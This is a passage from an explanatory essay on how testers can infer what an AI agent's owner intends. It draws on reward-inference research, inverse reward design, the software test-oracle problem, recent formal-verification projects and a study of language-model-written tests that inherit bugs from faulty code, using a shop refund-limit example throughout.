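| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The owner objects to everything the agent does, and the builder always chose the worst option |

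Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce π, so it can hardly be much simpler than π. Each pair in the table consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the minimum. A realistic account of a person has to be longer, because it must include how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite, because if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length.

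The results on the three simple pairs hold only for "reasonable" computer languages, since someone could contrive a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic pairs are complex, but they state this as a conjecture and do not prove it.

The pair (p_g, R_π) has the same form as a derived specification. Its reward function rewards doing whatever the policy does, so the policy gets a perfect score in every situation. An observer who preferred simple explanations would tend to favor this pair, which is the one account on which the builder cannot have made a mistake.

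Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing what people want. People often agree in their judgements of each other's wishes and lapses, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is the usual assumption that people choose near-rationally, although it is too strong for people with systematic biases. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as a tendency to discount the future, or started with a near-rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer what people want.

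When testers treat a prompt as evidence of what its owner wants, they rely on assumptions about builders, for example that a wrong limit is more likely to be a mistake than sabotage. These assumptions are reasonable, but a tester could not have learned them from the prompt itself.

Reading an agent's implementation can also help show what was intended. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand when she could fold. She may want money and think that her cards will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. For this hand the two aims are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same move. Anyone who could read her decision procedure might tell them apart, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from her opponent's behaviour. This works only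 if the labels in the procedure mean what they appear to mean. An agent's prompt and code contain many such labels, and a tester who reads "refund limit" learns much more than one who only watches refunds, provided that the builder used the words in the ordinary way.

### A written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned one such assumption into a formula. They imagine an engineer writing a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She does not think of lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive into lava, because the function does not give lava a sensible value.

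They call the function she wrote the proxy reward, and propose that the robot should treat it as an observation about her true reward. The proxy's meaning depends on the world she was designing for. Their central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour, by the true reward, in that world:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

The left side is the probability that a designer with true reward w\* writes the proxy w̃ when she has the world M̃ in mind. The symbols have these meanings:

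- w̃ and w\* are lists of weights. Each weight gives the value of one feature, such as a step on grass.
- M̃ is the training environment, the world she is designing for.
- ξ is a trajectory, one complete run of the robot, and φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the run contains.
- w\*ᵀφ(ξ) multiplies each feature by its true weight and adds up the results, which gives the run's true value.
- π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that a robot following the proxy in that world takes the run ξ, and E averages over those runs.
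- β measures how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she is equally likely to write any proxy, and at a very high β she almost always writes one of the best.
- ∝ means "is proportional to".

Bayes' rule then reverses the direction and gives the probability that some candidate w is the true reward:

P(w = w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ [ exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w) ] · P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone sees the proxy. φ̃ is the average of the features over the runs that the proxy produces in M̃. Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β · wᵀφ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by Z̃(w) prevents a candidate that gives high value to every possible run from looking probable no matter what the designer wrote. Computing Z̃(w) exactly requires solving the robot's planning problem separately for each possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations.

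M̃ contains no lava, so a candidate's weight on lava does not affect wᵀφ̃ or Z̃(w). Two candidates that differ only in that weight therefore have the same likelihood. Observing the proxy does not move the robot's beliefs about lava from its prior, even if the designer's formula happens to include a weight for it.

The researchers tried this in 2017 in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer's reward came from 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. One robot followed the proxy literally. The others drew a set of possible true rewards from the formula and planned for the worst of them, because planning for the average would have ignored the uncertainty. These cautious robots ended up in lava less often, and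 they also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava. All the methods did much worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

The experiments used toy worlds and simulated designers. They therefore show that the inference works when designers err in the way the formula assumes, but give little evidence of how real people err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for systematic errors. A prompt writer who misheard the owner makes such an error. For the shop's original mistake, the formula would assign some probability to a 100-euro limit but more to 1,000, and the more competent the writer was assumed to be, the higher the probability of 1,000 would be.

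Later papers vary the set-up. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) stresses that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly, and that the inference needs a prior over the possible true rewards. Where the proxy provides no evidence, the inference depends entirely on that prior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each of several environments and treats the proxies as independent, given the true reward. Each proxy then adds its own evidence, and together they cover more situations. The assumption fails if the designer copies a mistake from one proxy to the next. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, and the proxy depends on the agent's actual environment only through the true reward. This means the designer has no special foresight about where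 the agent will work.

### Instructions as choices

System prompts contain sentences, and few of them contain weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general formula that covers both. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice among options, which people make more or less well by the light of what they want:

P(c\* | r, C) = exp( β · E[r(ξ)], ξ ~ ψ(c\*) ) / Σ exp( β · E[r(ξ)], ξ ~ ψ(c) )

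Here r is the true reward, C is the set of options and c\* is the one the person chose. The grounding function ψ maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, and the sum runs over every option c in C. Inverse reward design is the case where the person chooses a written reward function. The options are then the proxies the designer could have written, and ψ gives the behaviour that each produces in training.

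The same formula applies to acts that nobody meant as messages. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence that they preferred it to stop. If nobody has walked on a carpet beside a paved path, that suggests people have been avoiding the carpet on purpose.

For an instruction, the options are the other things the speaker could have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this perfectly, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. The robot has to consider why the speaker chose these words over the alternatives, as well as which behaviour the words permit.

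A system prompt is a collection of such instructions. Its words alone are incomplete evidence because the formula also requires C, the set of options the writer chose from, and the prompt doesn't include the sentences its writer rejected. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an interpreter who guesses the options wrongly may infer the wrong reward. They also warn that a robot with a bad model of people might do worse than one with a reward function that a designer wrote by hand.

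### One hundred of what?

Suppose the shop has corrected the mistake in its prompt, which now reads "refund up to 100 without approval". All the shop's prices are in euros, so nobody writes the currency. A year later the shop opens a Danish website with prices in kroner, at about 7.5 kroner to the euro. A Danish customer returns a lamp and asks for 400 kroner, which is about 53 euros. Should the agent pay?

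The agent should issue the refund without asking a manager if the owner meant 100 euros' worth, but it should ask first if the owner meant 100 units of the customer's currency. The prompt doesn't show which the owner meant. As the formulas above show, both limits call for exactly the same refunds in a shop where every price is in euros, so a writer with either intention would have had the same reasons to write "100".

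Suppose, for example, that the writer had five typical requests in mind, for 20, 60, 90, 300 and 800 euros, and considered three possible limits: 50, 100 and 500 euros. Let the true reward of a limit be the number of requests the agent would handle as the owner wants, and let β be 1. If the owner wants a limit of 100, then writing 50 gets three requests right, writing 100 gets all five and writing 500 gets four. The probability that the writer chooses 100 is e⁵ / (e³ + e⁵ + e⁴), or 0.67. If the owner wants a limit of 500, the same three choices get two, four and five requests right, and the probability of writing 100 drops to 0.26. The starting beliefs in the table are illustrative.

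| What the owner wants | Belief before reading the prompt | Probability of writing "100" | Belief after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 euros' worth, in any currency | 50% | 0.67 | 61.2% |
| Up to 100 units of the local currency | 20% | 0.67 | 24.5% |
| Up to 500 euros' worth, in any currency | 30% | 0.26 | 14.3% |

The prompt is evidence about the size of the limit, and it more than halves the probability of 500 euros. But the euro reading is two and a half times as likely as the local-currency reading both before and after considering the prompt. A more careful writer would have a higher β, which would bring the probability of 500 euros closer to zero without changing that ratio.

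The ratio came from the prior. A tester might offer a sensible defence of it based on general knowledge of shops: 100 kroner is only about 13 euros, and a shop that trusts its agent with 100 euros would hardly want a manager to approve a refund of 14. Running the agent would not show what this owner intended either. If it pays the 400 kroner, the tester learns how the language model interprets a bare "100", but the model has no more information about the owner's intent than the tester does.

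The same words could have been informative if the shop had already been selling in both currencies when somebody wrote the prompt. A writer who meant euros would have had good reason to add the word "euros", since a bare number could mislead the agent whenever a Danish customer wrote in. Leaving it out would be evidence that the writer meant the local currency, or was careless. To interpret the sentence, a tester therefore needs to know when it was written and which currencies the shop was selling in at the time. The prompt itself usually doesn't include the date, though its revision history may.

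An instruction written specifically for Denmark would be stronger evidence of intent. If the Danish delivery rules convert all other amounts from euros, that supports reading the refund limit as euros too. Similarly, an extra proxy reward written for a new environment would add evidence about a robot's intended reward.

Until then, the shop could plan for the worse case, as the cautious robots did. The agent would send every Danish refund between 100 and 750 kroner to a manager, since the two readings disagree only in that range. This prevents payments the owner might not want, but some customers will wait for money the owner would gladly have paid at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw the same drawback in Lavaland, where a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with mistaken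 objectives. One short question would be enough in the shop's case, but a tester who had only extracted "refund up to 100" from the prompt might never think to ask it.

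## What the oracle problem in software testing shows

Software testers had to work without a reliable statement of intent long before AI agents existed. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to Barr and colleagues. In a later survey, quoted in DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015), Howden wrote that testing requires "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". The mechanism could be a table, hand-calculated values, a simulation or an informal description of the requirements. A table made by running the program and copying its output would look the same but would not be external.

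Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that testers often have no such mechanism. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if using one would be impractical. A typical case is a program that people write to find an answer they don't already know. She also counted programs whose testers misunderstand the problem, because those testers compare the output with a specification other than the original. A tester who takes the 1,000-euro limit from the shop's prompt also compares the output with something other than the original specification, even without misreading anything.

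Weyuker's advice was to use partial oracles. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. Few people know the answer offhand, but anyone can reject 7,000,000. Similarly, a tester who doesn't know the shop's refund limit can reject a refund larger than the item's price.

In their 2015 survey, Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the oracle's source of information. They counted 317 on specified oracles, 245 on derived oracles and 76 on implicit oracles. The other 56 dealt with cases where no automated oracle is available and a person has to judge.

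A sound oracle, in the survey's terms, accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and a complete one accepts all of it. Suppose a tester builds an oracle D by copying the behaviour of a program f. For every input x that it covers, the oracle accepts an output y under this condition:

D(x, y) = true if and only if y = f(x)

The program f passes all of these tests, whatever it does. The oracle is sound only if f was already correct on every input the oracle covers. If the shop's tester takes the rules from the prompt, the oracle is neither sound nor complete, as the two refund requests from earlier show:

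| Kind of oracle | In the shop | Agent pays 400 euros for the lamp | Agent declines to pay 900 euros for the wardrobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | The written refund policy | Fail | Pass |
| Derived from the agent | Rules taken from its prompt | Pass | Fail |
| Implicit | No crash or failed tool call | Pass | Pass |
| Human | The owner reads the conversation | Fail | Pass |

### Specified oracles

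A specified oracle gets its information from a statement of required behaviour, often in a formal language. It can catch a wrong limit in the shop's prompt because the written policy has a different one, but testing the agent alone won't reveal a mistake in the policy itself. Barr and colleagues make this point about DAISTS, an early system that ran equations about a data structure alongside the program. When the two disagreed, the fault could be in either.

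Whether a specification can expose a developer's mistakes depends partly on who writes it and when. The survey traces assertions, which are checks that programmers place inside the code, back to Alan Turing. He wanted developers to write the assertions and separate testers to check them. But developers usually write assertions along with the code, so the same mistaken belief can end up in both.

Writing a specification early can expose a mistake before there is code to test. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers began formally verifying a rule about account balances on the Monad blockchain when they had only a written proposal. Within a few weeks, while trying to prove a property they call fee solvency, they found a bug in the design. Tests derived from a faithful implementation of that design would have passed despite the bug.

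Formal specifications contain mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification firm Cryspen, describes one in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method defined in the US standard FIPS 203. Since its first version in August 2024, the specification had computed a different function from the one in the standard. A complete proof would therefore have confirmed that the code matched the wrong function. Comparing the specification with FIPS 203, a document outside the project, revealed the mistake. Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, stresses in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* the need to state exactly what a firm has verified and against which specification.

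This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case where a few short prompts to Claude Opus 5.5 produced a formal model of a software kit and 16 sets of proposed fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

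### Recording what the program does

Barr and colleagues call an oracle derived if its information comes from documentation, recorded runs, other versions of the program or similar material. Testers fall back on derived oracles because specifications go out of date quickly, if they exist at all. The derived specifications discussed so far come from the implementation under test, but a derived oracle can also be a second program that another team wrote independently. Its mistakes may well differ from those of the implementation.

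Two well-known tools for Java, EvoSuite and Randoop, work much closer to the implementation. If the shop's refund rule were a piece of Java code, they would produce a test in roughly these steps:

1. The tool chooses a sequence of calls, such as creating a 400-euro order and asking whether a refund needs approval.
2. It runs the sequence on the current program.
3. It records the result, in this case that no approval is needed.
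4. It writes an assertion that later runs must give the same result.

The tools choose their calls differently. Randoop extends random call sequences that have run without errors, and it also checks a few general rules, such as that an object is equal to itself. EvoSuite evolves a whole set of tests to cover as much code as possible, then keeps the assertions that best detect small artificial changes to the program. Both tools record the result the program produces, without anyone asking the owner about the 400 euros.

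When the shop corrects its limit, some of these assertions have to change. Barr and colleagues write the new oracle as a combination of the old one, Dᵢ, and a set of new verdicts, ΔD:

Dᵢ₊₁(α) = ΔD(α) where ΔD is defined, and Dᵢ(α) everywhere else

For the shop, ΔD covers refunds above 100 and up to 1,000 euros. The old tests are still correct for smaller and larger refunds, so the shop can keep them. But somebody has to supply ΔD, and the survey notes that methods for extending test suites still needed work on the expected results as well as the inputs.

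Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015) tested EvoSuite, Randoop and a commercial tool on 357 faults from real Java projects in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*. They generated tests from the corrected version of each program and ran them on the faulty one. Together, the tools detected 55.7% of the faults, but only 19.9% of the individual test suites detected a fault. These conditions favoured the tools, because they had correct behaviour to copy. If they had generated tests from the faulty version, an assertion about the faulty result would have recorded that result as correct.

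*Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined TOGA, a neural network that predicts what a test should expect. Earlier experiments had given TOGA call sequences that a tool generated from corrected programs. This inflated the number of bugs TOGA found by 61.8%, so even the choice of which methods to call can carry information from the correction. A much simpler method, which only checked that the program raised no exception, found 61% as many bugs as TOGA.

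A person can correct the recorded results, but may not notice which ones are wrong. In a 2013 experiment by Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 49 people tested Java classes either by hand or with help from EvoSuite. The tool increased code coverage by up to 300%, but its users did not find measurably more bugs.

### Inferring rules from many runs

Some tools look for general rules instead of recording single results. Daikon, which Ernst and colleagues developed, starts with a list of possible invariants, which are conditions that might always hold. It runs the program on many inputs and discards every invariant that some run violates. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, the set that remains after n observations r₁ to rₙ is:

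Iₙ = { x ∈ I | every observation r₁, …, rₙ satisfies x }

Suppose the shop's list includes the rule "refunds without approval are at most 100 euros" and the same rule with a limit of 1,000 euros. The agent pays refunds of 20, 60, 90 and 400 euros without approval. The 400-euro refund eliminates the rule with the 100-euro limit but not the other, so the resulting oracle will accept other refunds of that size.

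If the recording had stopped after the 90-euro refund, the 100-euro rule would have survived, and the oracle would have rejected the lamp refund. It would have done so even if the shop's owner wanted a limit of 1,000 euros, because the inferred rule depends only on which customers came first. The survey describes oracles of this type as unsound. People can filter the inferred rules, but in a study that the survey cites, they misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

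Specification mining infers the order in which a program's steps should happen. Ammons, Bodík and Larus introduced it in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They assumed that a working program is debugged well enough to contain strong hints about the correct rules. Their tool records how programs use a shared software interface, finds the frequent patterns and summarises them as a state machine, a map of which steps may follow which. A programmer can inspect the result and use it to look for bugs, and the researchers found serious ones this way.

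A rule learned from running programs can find bugs in them when the mistakes are rare. If the shop's agent checks the customer's identity in 98 out of 100 refund conversations, the state machine will probably include the check, and the two exceptions will stand out. But if the agent never asks for approval of a 400-euro refund, paying without approval becomes part of the learned pattern. Mining can therefore expose inconsistent behavior, but not a mistake in the prompt that affects every conversation.

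Barr and colleagues restate Weyuker's stricter account of how testing relates to inference. A set of tests is adequate for a program P with specification S if the program one would infer from those tests is equivalent to both P and S. Recording more runs of P can bring the inferred program closer to P, but it doesn't help establish that P is equivalent to S. For that, the tester still needs to get S from another source.

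### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing checks how the results of several runs relate to one another, so the tester does not need to know any single result in advance. Barr and colleagues use the example of a program p that computes eˣ. Since eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1 for every a, the tester can run p on 0.3 and −0.3, multiply the outputs and check that the product is 1, allowing for rounding. If it isn't, the program is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the value of e^0.3.

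The relation comes from knowledge of exponentials, so it can expose a mistake that the programmer built into p. But it is only partial evidence of what p should do. A program that computes 2ˣ by mistake will pass, because 2ᵃ · 2⁻ᵃ is also 1.

The shop could try the same approach with its Danish website. Two refunds of equal value should presumably get equal treatment, so the tester sends one request for 400 kroner and another for 53 euros. If the agent pays the euros but refers the kroner to a manager, the relation fails, and the tester can see this without knowing the limit. Because the agent may act differently from run to run, the tester should repeat both requests many times and compare how often it pays each one, a method the survey calls statistical metamorphic testing.

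Whether the result is a fault still depends on what the owner intended, and the owner may have wanted a limit of 100 in whatever currency the customer uses. Equal treatment is only a plausible assumption about that intent. The relation also can't test whether the limit is the right size, since an agent that allows refunds worth up to 1,000 euros in either currency treats both equally.

A metamorphic relation is also only as independent as its source. Barr and colleagues describe these relations as properties of the ground truth, but class them as derived because testers usually infer them by looking inside the program. A tester who derives a relation from a conversion table in the shop's code will copy any wrong exchange rate in that table. Barr and colleagues also suggest that a tool could look for relations that hold across many runs and propose them to a developer, whose answer would then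 provide the outside evidence.

Despite these limits, metamorphic testing had received more attention than any of the four other families of techniques for programs without a usable oracle when Patel and Hierons (2018) reviewed 137 papers in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*.

### Implicit oracles and the proofs for 123 libraries

An implicit oracle relies on knowledge that applies to nearly all programs, such as that they should not crash or write outside their own memory. It requires no specification or domain knowledge, so it is well suited to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for failures. But Barr and colleagues mention that a crash may be acceptable, or even desired, in systems designed to find crashes.

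Proofs take the approach much further because they cover all the inputs within their scope, whereas fuzzing can only try some of the possible inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

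According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which fuzz tests enter the libraries. They show that the tested programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project got its specifications by automatically converting existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. In the process, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These are faults by almost anyone's standard, so nobody had to ask what each library's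 developers intended.

This generality also means that the proofs contain very little about a program's purpose. A program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy the no-crash property. So would an image library that returned a blank image for every file, unless a fuzz test included an assertion about the image. Such assertions record some intent, but only what the test's author thought to write down.

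A similar proof about the refund tool would be useful to the shop, but it would hold equally well whether the limit were 100 euros or 1,000. An implicit oracle can catch a mistake in the prompt only if the mistake leads to an obvious failure. For instance, if the prompt told the agent to use a refund tool that does not exist, the failed calls would reveal the mistake. The lamp refund causes no error, so an implicit oracle would not catch it.

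Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines "logic bugs" as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules about how software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Unlike a crash detector, a language model has general knowledge of how software should behave.

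Other proofs address the code's purpose more directly. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, conforms to RFC 1950. This RFC is a published description of the zlib format, so the proof checks the code against a document from outside the kernel.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. One property is authentication, meaning that users are communicating with the people they think they are. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if a checker verified it against the approved specification. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on some 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the machine. People still have to judge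 whether those 26,000 lines are right.

### People as the last resort

When nothing else can serve as an oracle, a person has to decide. Barr and colleagues explain that people may know about informal specifications, norms and the business itself. This knowledge lets them catch any kind of specification fault, including a mistake in a written policy. Barr and colleagues also allow the view that human judgements are correct by definition, which makes correctness subjective. That view is nearly right for the shop's refund limit, because the owner's considered decision settles what the agent should do.

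The same doesn't apply to everyone. In experiments the survey cites, researchers put testing questions to members of the public on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that participants needed enough documentation to tell correct results from incorrect ones. A stranger judging the lamp refund would need the shop's policy as much as a computer would.

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* discusses James Bach and Michael Bolton's list of the comparisons people make when they call something a bug. They may compare a program's behaviour with other parts of the same product, such as its past versions or other functions. They may also use advertisements, regulations, similar products or users' expectations, which can reveal mistakes that run through the whole product. The article describes the list as useful for explaining a bug but too vague for designing automated tests. Students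 who had memorised it kept reciting it in exams when they should have proposed a specific check.

### When present behaviour is the right standard

Sometimes the people entitled to decide what a program should do want it to keep doing what it does now. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from more than 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner wanted to prevent a class of memory errors that Zig allows and Rust largely rules out. Everything else was supposed to stay the same, so he chose a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible.

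The old program was therefore the right standard for most of the new one. In a trial with three files, two reviewing instances of Claude checked whether each Rust file matched the behaviour of the Zig original. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, with about a million assertions, so they could run the same tests on both versions. Any mistake Claude made in translation would not be in the Zig code, so the old program was an independent source for finding it. But a faithful translation would keep any mistake that was already in the Zig code and that no test detected.

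Even here, the old behaviour was only part of the standard. Sumner lists memory leaks and crashes in the Zig version that nobody wanted to preserve. People decided to exclude them, and they could not have derived that decision from the Zig code. The reviewing models also caught faults without consulting the old program. In one case, the new code freed memory that another part of the program was still using, and would later have freed it again. The reviewer, which had seen only the proposed change, could recognise this fault because it is an error in any program.

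After the port, the developers looked for faults that a comparison with the Zig version might miss. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* mentions 11 rounds of security review and continuous fuzzing. Willison (2026) found in July that the Rust version was already running in production inside Claude Code, apparently on millions of devices.

Translation between proof languages is an even clearer case. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads source code in the proof language Rocq and generates a theorem that any valid translation into another language, Lean, must satisfy. The specification rightly comes entirely from the existing code, because the task is to preserve what that code means, and a translation that changed a definition's meaning, even to improve it, would fail.

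Old software may also be the best remaining record of what people wanted. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues against paying for AI-generated replacements of popular open-source programs, even formally verified ones. Much of the knowledge about how those programs should behave is scattered across emails, issue reports and social media posts. Some odd behaviour in an old program may be there because a user complained years ago, and a developer who rewrites the program from the official documents could easily leave it out.

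The shop faces a small version of this problem when it regression-tests a new language model for its agent against last month's conversations. Those conversations are a sensible standard for behavior the owner has seen and accepted, but an owner who has looked only at small refunds has not accepted the 1,000-euro limit.

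## Tests that language models write from faulty code

Tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop build tests from what a program returns, so any wrong output they record becomes the expected result. A language model might do better, because it also uses the names that programmers chose and was trained on many other programs. It may therefore predict a result that the code would not produce.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 318 Java methods (named pieces of a program) from Defects4J, a collection of real defects that pairs each faulty program with its corrected version. The methods cover 233 defects in 17 open-source projects. Eleven models wrote tests for these methods. Two of the models did so both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 configurations in total. Each configuration wrote one set of tests from the faulty methods and another from the corrected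 ones, and the researchers ran every test on both versions.

### Four possible results

One of the methods, StringUtils.equals, should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java programs can store text in several forms, such as a fixed String or an editable StringBuilder. The corrected method compares the characters regardless of form, but the faulty one uses a built-in comparison that returns false whenever the second text is not a String. A model that had seen the faulty method wrote a test requiring "abc" stored as a String and "abc" stored as a StringBuilder to count as different.

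The table gives the four ways a test can turn out, with examples for this method.

| Faulty version | Corrected version | Kind of test | What such a test might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Misses the fault | "abc" equals "abc" when both are Strings |
| Fail | Pass | Effective | "abc" equals "abc" in two different forms |
| Pass | Fail | Misguided | "abc" does not equal "abc" in two different forms |
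| Fail | Fail | Wrong about both versions | "abc" equals "abd" |

When the models worked from faulty code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided and 2.98% were effective. When they worked from corrected code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% were effective. Faulty code led to about eight times as many misguided tests and roughly a third as many effective ones. Someone looking for an unknown fault doesn't have the corrected code, so the results from it only show how much harm the faulty code does. All the percentages are small because most tests never reach the fault. About 94% of the tests that passed on a faulty method also passed on the corrected one.

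Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in the probabilities that models assign to a test. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a test T with tokens t₁ to tₙ and code C, they computed the average log-probability:

S(T, C) = (1/n) · Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

DeepSeek-V3 scored tests written by other developers' models. Misguided tests had an average log-probability per token of −1.21 given the faulty code and −1.31 given the corrected code. Effective tests were more probable given the corrected code, averaging −1.23 compared with −1.30 for the faulty code. Two other models gave the same pattern. Over a 50-token test, a difference of 0.10 per token makes the test about 150 times as probable.

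Configurations that wrote more effective tests from corrected code also wrote more misguided ones from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that understands code better also adopts its mistakes more readily. Part of the correlation may arise because a configuration that writes more tests, or more tests that compile, tends to have more of both kinds. The correlation between the percentages, which allows for the number of tests, was lower at 0.72. The sample of thirteen configurations is also small, and the models date from around 2025.

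### Descriptions written from the same faulty code

We would expect these results from the circularity argument, but the next experiment is harder to reconcile with it. Zhao and colleagues asked each model to describe in a short comment what the faulty method was for. They then replaced the method's body with that description and gave it to the same model, along with the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding class. Nobody had told the model what the right behaviour was, but the average number of effective tests still rose from 104 to 187.

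It rose to 230 with a more demanding prompt that asked the model to look critically for logical mistakes and missing safeguards, and then describe a correct version of the method. The table compares these results with those from several variations.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 |
| Faulty code and its description | 146 | 122 |
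| Faulty code, with instructions to look for mistakes first | 174 | 138 |
| Neither code nor description | 64 | 95 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 |
| Description only, after critical analysis | 87 | 230 |
| Corrected code | 16 | 304 |

Keeping the code beside the description removed most of the gain. Telling the model to look for mistakes with the code still in view raised the number of effective tests somewhat, but it produced more misguided tests than any other approach. The faulty body also did little to help models find the fault, since models that saw neither the body nor a description wrote nearly as many effective tests as models that saw the body. However, many of the other tests from models that saw neither were poor guesses. Only 57% passed on at least one version of the method, compared with 81% of the tests written from descriptions.

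The gain is smaller as a share of all tests, because the models wrote more tests from descriptions. Effective tests rose from 2.98% of the total when models worked from the code to 4.50% with descriptions, and to 4.98% with critical analysis. The best approach found the fault in only 87 of the 318 methods on average. A tester would also have to sort real faults from false alarms without a corrected version to compare against. With critical analysis, about 18% of the tests failed on both the faulty and corrected versions. Only about 22% of the tests that ran and failed on the faulty code had detected the actual fault, compared with about 15% when models worked from the code.

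For one of the methods, the quality of the tests depended on a single sentence in the description. The method builds the part of a web page that displays a tooltip, and it should first "escape" characters such as quotation marks so that they cannot break the page. The faulty version inserts the text without escaping it. The first description made escaping the caller's responsibility, and it led to three misguided tests and no effective ones. After critical analysis, the description made escaping the method's own responsibility, and it led to five effective tests and no misguided ones.

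Two people independently inspected all 636 descriptions that two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, wrote after critical analysis. They recorded whether each description kept the bug or recovered the correct behaviour, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Description | Gemini: descriptions | Gemini: fault found | Gemini: misguided test | Qwen: descriptions | Qwen: fault found | Qwen: misguided test |
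|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered the correct behaviour | 198 (62%) | 80 | 13 | 151 (47%) | 55 | 11 |
| Did neither | 72 (23%) | 14 | 6 | 101 (32%) | 17 | 6 |
| Kept the bug | 48 (15%) | 6 | 24 | 66 (21%) | 14 | 23 |

The columns for faults and misguided tests count methods with at least one test of that kind. A description that kept the bug was several times as likely to lead to a misguided test as one that recovered the correct behaviour. But fewer than half of the descriptions that recovered the correct behaviour led to a test that found the fault.

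### Where the correct behaviour comes from

A description of faulty code can contain the right behaviour because some of the evidence for that behaviour is in the implementation. The name "equals" suggests that the method compares contents, and its input types show that it should accept text in more than one form. Only the body conflicts with this. The rest of the evidence comes from the model's training, which included many other comparison methods and many examples of web pages that escape their text.

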